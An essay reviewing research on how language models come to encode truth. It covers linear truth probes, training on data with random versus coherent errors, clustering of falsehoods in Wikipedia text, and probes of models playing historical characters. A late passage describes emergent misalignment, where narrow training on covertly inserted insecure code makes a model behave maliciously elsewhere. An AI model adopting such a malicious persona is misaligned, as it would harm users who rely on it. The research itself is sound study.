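In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built data in which the only clue to a text's reliability is whether its statements are correct. Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects (such as "the capital of France") and y and y′ are attributes (such as "Paris"). Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, the experimenters draw both at random from the full list of attributes. The two statements therefore share a hidden truth value, T.

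A model that has memorized the correct attributes can use the first statement to predict the second. If y is correct, y′ almost certainly is too. If y is wrong, y′ could be anything, so the model should spread its probability over the whole list. A model that ignores T can do no better than give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes. As |A| grows, the average loss that a model saves by knowing T approaches

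H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is one bit per prediction. At ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiments, it is only 0.08 bits.

The formula is accurate only when the list of attributes is long, because a randomly drawn attribute is sometimes correct by chance. With two attributes and ρ = 0.5, the saving would be 0.31 bits instead of 1. With the 512 attributes in the main experiments, the formula is accurate to within 1%.

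Ravfogel and colleagues found that a saving of just 0.08 bits was enough for a truth signal to emerge in a transformer with one attention layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block. The model memorized the correct attributes in under 1,000 batches, but a linear classifier could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when the signal appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute for x′ when the first statement was false.

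The signal arises at x′, where the attention layer roughly averages the contributions of x and y. These largely cancel only if y is the correct attribute. Normalization then rescales the result to a standard length, which makes the model's prediction sharper after a true statement than after a false one. The classifier worked only on activations after normalization. "True" here means that a statement matches what the model has memorized, which is whatever claim appears most often in the training data.

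Ordinary small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences also memorized first and developed a truth signal later. But each model's training data covered only one kind of fact, so the experiment can't show whether a truth signal learned on one topic works on another. The persona hypothesis is supposed to explain that kind of transfer.

The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, an existing 8-billion-parameter model, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted the activations in one layer along the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones, the correct answer generally became more likely, even after false sentences. Unlike a probe result, this shows that the direction affects the output, but not which feature of the training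 data produced the direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues contrast their theory with earlier persona accounts, which in their view rely on links between particular words and truthfulness. That description fits the arithmetic data, where the agent's name indicates whether the answer is true. It is less fair to the hypothesis itself, because Joshi and colleagues mention consistency with certain facts as one feature that could define a group. One could also read each x y x′ y′ sequence as written by an author who is either always right or always guessing. On that reading, the sequences contain an unnamed truthful persona, and the result extends the persona hypothesis more than it competes with it.

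In these experiments, the two statements in each example were always either both true or both false. The results show that this correlation is enough for a truth signal to develop, but not that a model needs it, so they don't establish that a truthful persona is necessary. A simplified version of the network, with its attention pattern fixed in advance, developed a truth signal even when every training example was true. When the network learned its attention pattern instead, the signal didn't appear with purely true data, but it did appear when one example in a thousand was false. What a model needs from its data may therefore depend partly on its architecture.

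Another difference is that the false answers here are random, whereas each untruthful agent in the arithmetic data mostly follows a fixed rule. Randomness removes the symmetry between true and false labels, because only the correct attribute keeps recurring with its subject. If each subject instead had one fixed false attribute, knowing T would still save H₂(ρ), and the formula would be exact for a list of any length. But at ρ = 0.5 the two attributes would be equally common, and nothing in the data would show which was correct.

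### When the errors follow a rule

Joshi and colleagues leave open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the closely related question of whether a model prefers correct answers when the errors in its training data are unpredictable, and whether that preference survives when the errors follow a rule.

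The main training set has 5,000 mathematics problems, from arithmetic to differentiation, with worked solutions in English. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the set, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In the other, the errors are coherent, meaning that the wrong solutions to a given type of problem all contain the same systematic mistake. No token marks where a solution comes from.

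Measuring the preference takes some care. If a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among all the errors it considers possible. With ten equally likely errors, each gets 0.05, so the correct solution easily beats any one of them although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, and calculated

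share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)).

A model that only reproduces frequencies gets exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a coherent false rule. The share against the false rule was below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. For solutions of equal length, that share was 49.3%. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share stayed between 54% and 57% against random errors and between 49% and 51% against coherent ones.

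| False solutions in training | Parameters | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 86M | 59.0% |
| One false rule for each type of problem | 86M | 48.8% |
| A constant added to the first product | 86M | 55.6% |
| Random error, larger model | 474M | 54.9% |
| Error determined by one visible digit | 474M | 43.4% |
| Error determined by two visible digits | 474M | 49.2% |

The third row is an exception that Krestnikov reports but can't explain. The false rule there adds a constant to the first multiplication and does the remaining steps correctly. The models still preferred the correct solution, even though the false rule is coherent. One possible reason is that the false rule requires everything the true rule does plus an extra step. In Joshi and colleagues' probing test, the true and false rules both add a constant, so neither has the advantage of needing one less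 step.

The last two rows come from an experiment in which digits in the problem determined which error appeared. The correct share fell below 50% when a single digit was enough to predict the error. The correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared with that error alone, so the drop doesn't mean the model preferred the error. The model may just have been less sure of the correct answer.

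Krestnikov also withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper: that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that models of every size prefer correct answers. The first claim rested partly on an experiment with several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the rate at which the correct solution beat a sampled error from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. The below-chance result behind the second claim was an effect of solution length. The third claim failed on the main training set, where models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference, although they may be too weak for the measure to detect one.

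The result for coherent errors is relevant to the arithmetic experiments, whose false rules are also coherent. It suggests that a model given two consistent rules, equally common and with no information about the source, will usually favour neither. If so, any tendency towards the true rule in the arithmetic data has to come from what the model learns about the agents, which supports Joshi and colleagues' choice of data. When coherent errors outnumber correct solutions, models favour the more common false rule. With 60% of solutions following the false rule, Krestnikov's models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs.

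Coherent errors also resemble the falsehoods that Joshi and colleagues have in mind more closely than one-off mistakes do, because a popular misconception circulates in much the same form everywhere. Krestnikov tested similar errors in Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text ranked the original higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

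The random-error result is harder to reconcile with the claim that models can separate true from false only if truthful agents form a group. Krestnikov's models learned to favour correct solutions even though the data identified no agents. But Krestnikov measured the models' outputs and did not look for a truth signal in their activations, so the result isn't a direct counterexample.

A more direct test would modify Joshi and colleagues' comparison data, in which each agent is truthful on a separate quarter of the operators, so that agents answer randomly wherever they are untruthful. A well-trained model should then be confident when the answer will be true and unsure when it will be false. A probe could learn to detect that confidence on half of the operators and might well succeed on the rest. If it did, the probing result would not require a truthful persona.

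### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

In the arithmetic persona data, an agent who is truthful on one operator is truthful on all of them. Real text would have a similar pattern if a source that is right about one thing were more likely to be right about another. Ravfogel and colleagues' version of this idea, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

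To support it, they used a collection of documents in which annotators had labelled each event mentioned. After discarding uncertain cases, they had 71,274 mentions in 2,913 documents, and counted 2.09% of the mentions as "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with probability 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. They conclude that false assertions cluster in the same articles.

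But the labels don't mark false assertions. The collection comes from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which uses the label in question for an event that is "certain not to happen or have happened". In one of its examples, a train driver braked but was "unable to stop". The label applies to "stop" because the train didn't stop, but the sentence that reports this may be true. Annotators judged each event only from the text, so they couldn't identify a false claim that the text presents as fact.

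*MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took the documents from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. About a third concern military conflicts, and others describe hurricanes, concert tours and music festivals. Even an accurate article about a cancelled tour will mention several things that didn't happen.

The annotation rules may have added to the clustering. Li and colleagues list a rule that when annotators label an event as certainly not having happened, they should give the same label to any event marked as its precondition. One such label could therefore lead to others in the same document.

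Even at face value, the effect is small. "Twice the chance rate" means that if one mention in a document is a non-event, the probability that another mention is also a non-event rises from 2.1% to 4.3%, a correlation of about 0.02. The papers don't report correlations, but their figures allow a comparison with the synthetic data. For the arithmetic data, the values below assume that agents use the true rule with probability 0.9 where they are truthful and 0.1 elsewhere.

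| Data | What is compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues' sequences | Hidden truth values of the two statements | 1 |
| Arithmetic persona data | One agent's equations with two different operators | 0.64 |
| Arithmetic comparison data, 8 operators | One agent's equations with two different operators | −0.08 |
| Wikipedia introductions | Non-events in one document | 0.02 |

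The first three rows concern truth and the last does not, so 0.02 is not an estimate of how truth clusters on the web. The table does show how far apart the two arithmetic conditions are, and real sources probably fall between them. If truthful agents were wrong on a random quarter of the operators and untruthful agents were right on a random quarter, the correlation would be 0.16. Training models on data with several intermediate correlations would show whether generalization weakens gradually or stops at some point.

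To measure the correlation in real text, researchers would need expert-checked claims grouped by source and topic. Grouping them by document would not be enough, because the persona hypothesis depends on a source's accuracy on one topic, such as vaccines, predicting its accuracy on another, such as history.

### Characters in larger models

Research on larger models often uses "persona" to mean a character that the model imitates, such as Darwin or a helpful assistant. Such a character is closer to what Joshi and colleagues call an agent than to what they call a persona, which is a group of agents. The research is still relevant to their claim that a model infers who is writing and continues the text accordingly.

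Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures barely changed the scores from their truth probes. They compared two kinds of statement that are false today, those the figure would have believed and those on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have believed that light travels through an invisible aether, but he would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Across 15 characters, prompting without fine-tuning also had little effect on the probe scores.

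They also had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The results separate three kinds of training:

| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Used it in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
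| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the harmful fine-tuning row, the truth score is based on false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other two columns are based on a wider mix of statements. Intensive character training made the model about as stubborn as harmful fine-tuning did, but moved the truth score less than half as far. How firmly a model stands by a claim therefore does not reliably predict the truth score.

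These results are evidence against a simple version of the persona account, in which the truth signal only records whose voice the model is using. If that were right, the probe should have classified Darwin's mistakes as true when the model played Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe that distinguishes claims a character would believe from claims the character would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model seems to represent what the character believes separately from what is true. The researchers caution that the truth probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model treats it as true.

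Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops Claude, use the idea of characters more broadly in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

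This could explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something harmful makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A programmer who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious character more probable. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is weak evidence about the programmer's character, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear. Alpaca's gain in truthfulness after fine-tuning on true answers fits the same pattern, since true answers are evidence of an accurate character.

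Marks and colleagues draw on experiments by many other groups and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. Of the experiments they cite, the closest to the arithmetic work is by Tice and colleagues, who added more descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pre-training data. The resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly. This shows that pre-training text can shape an assistant's character, but the experiment varied only how often good or bad behaviour appeared in the text. It did not vary whether the same sources were truthful about different subjects.

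Neither the role-play study nor the persona selection model tests the claim that truthful sources must form a group. Sturgeon and colleagues modified models that were already pre-trained, and Marks and colleagues assume that pre-training text contains characters with consistent traits. A test at this scale would need two models pre-trained on the same true and false claims in the same proportions. In one model's data, the reliable sources would be reliable on every topic, while in the other's, each source would be reliable on only some topics.
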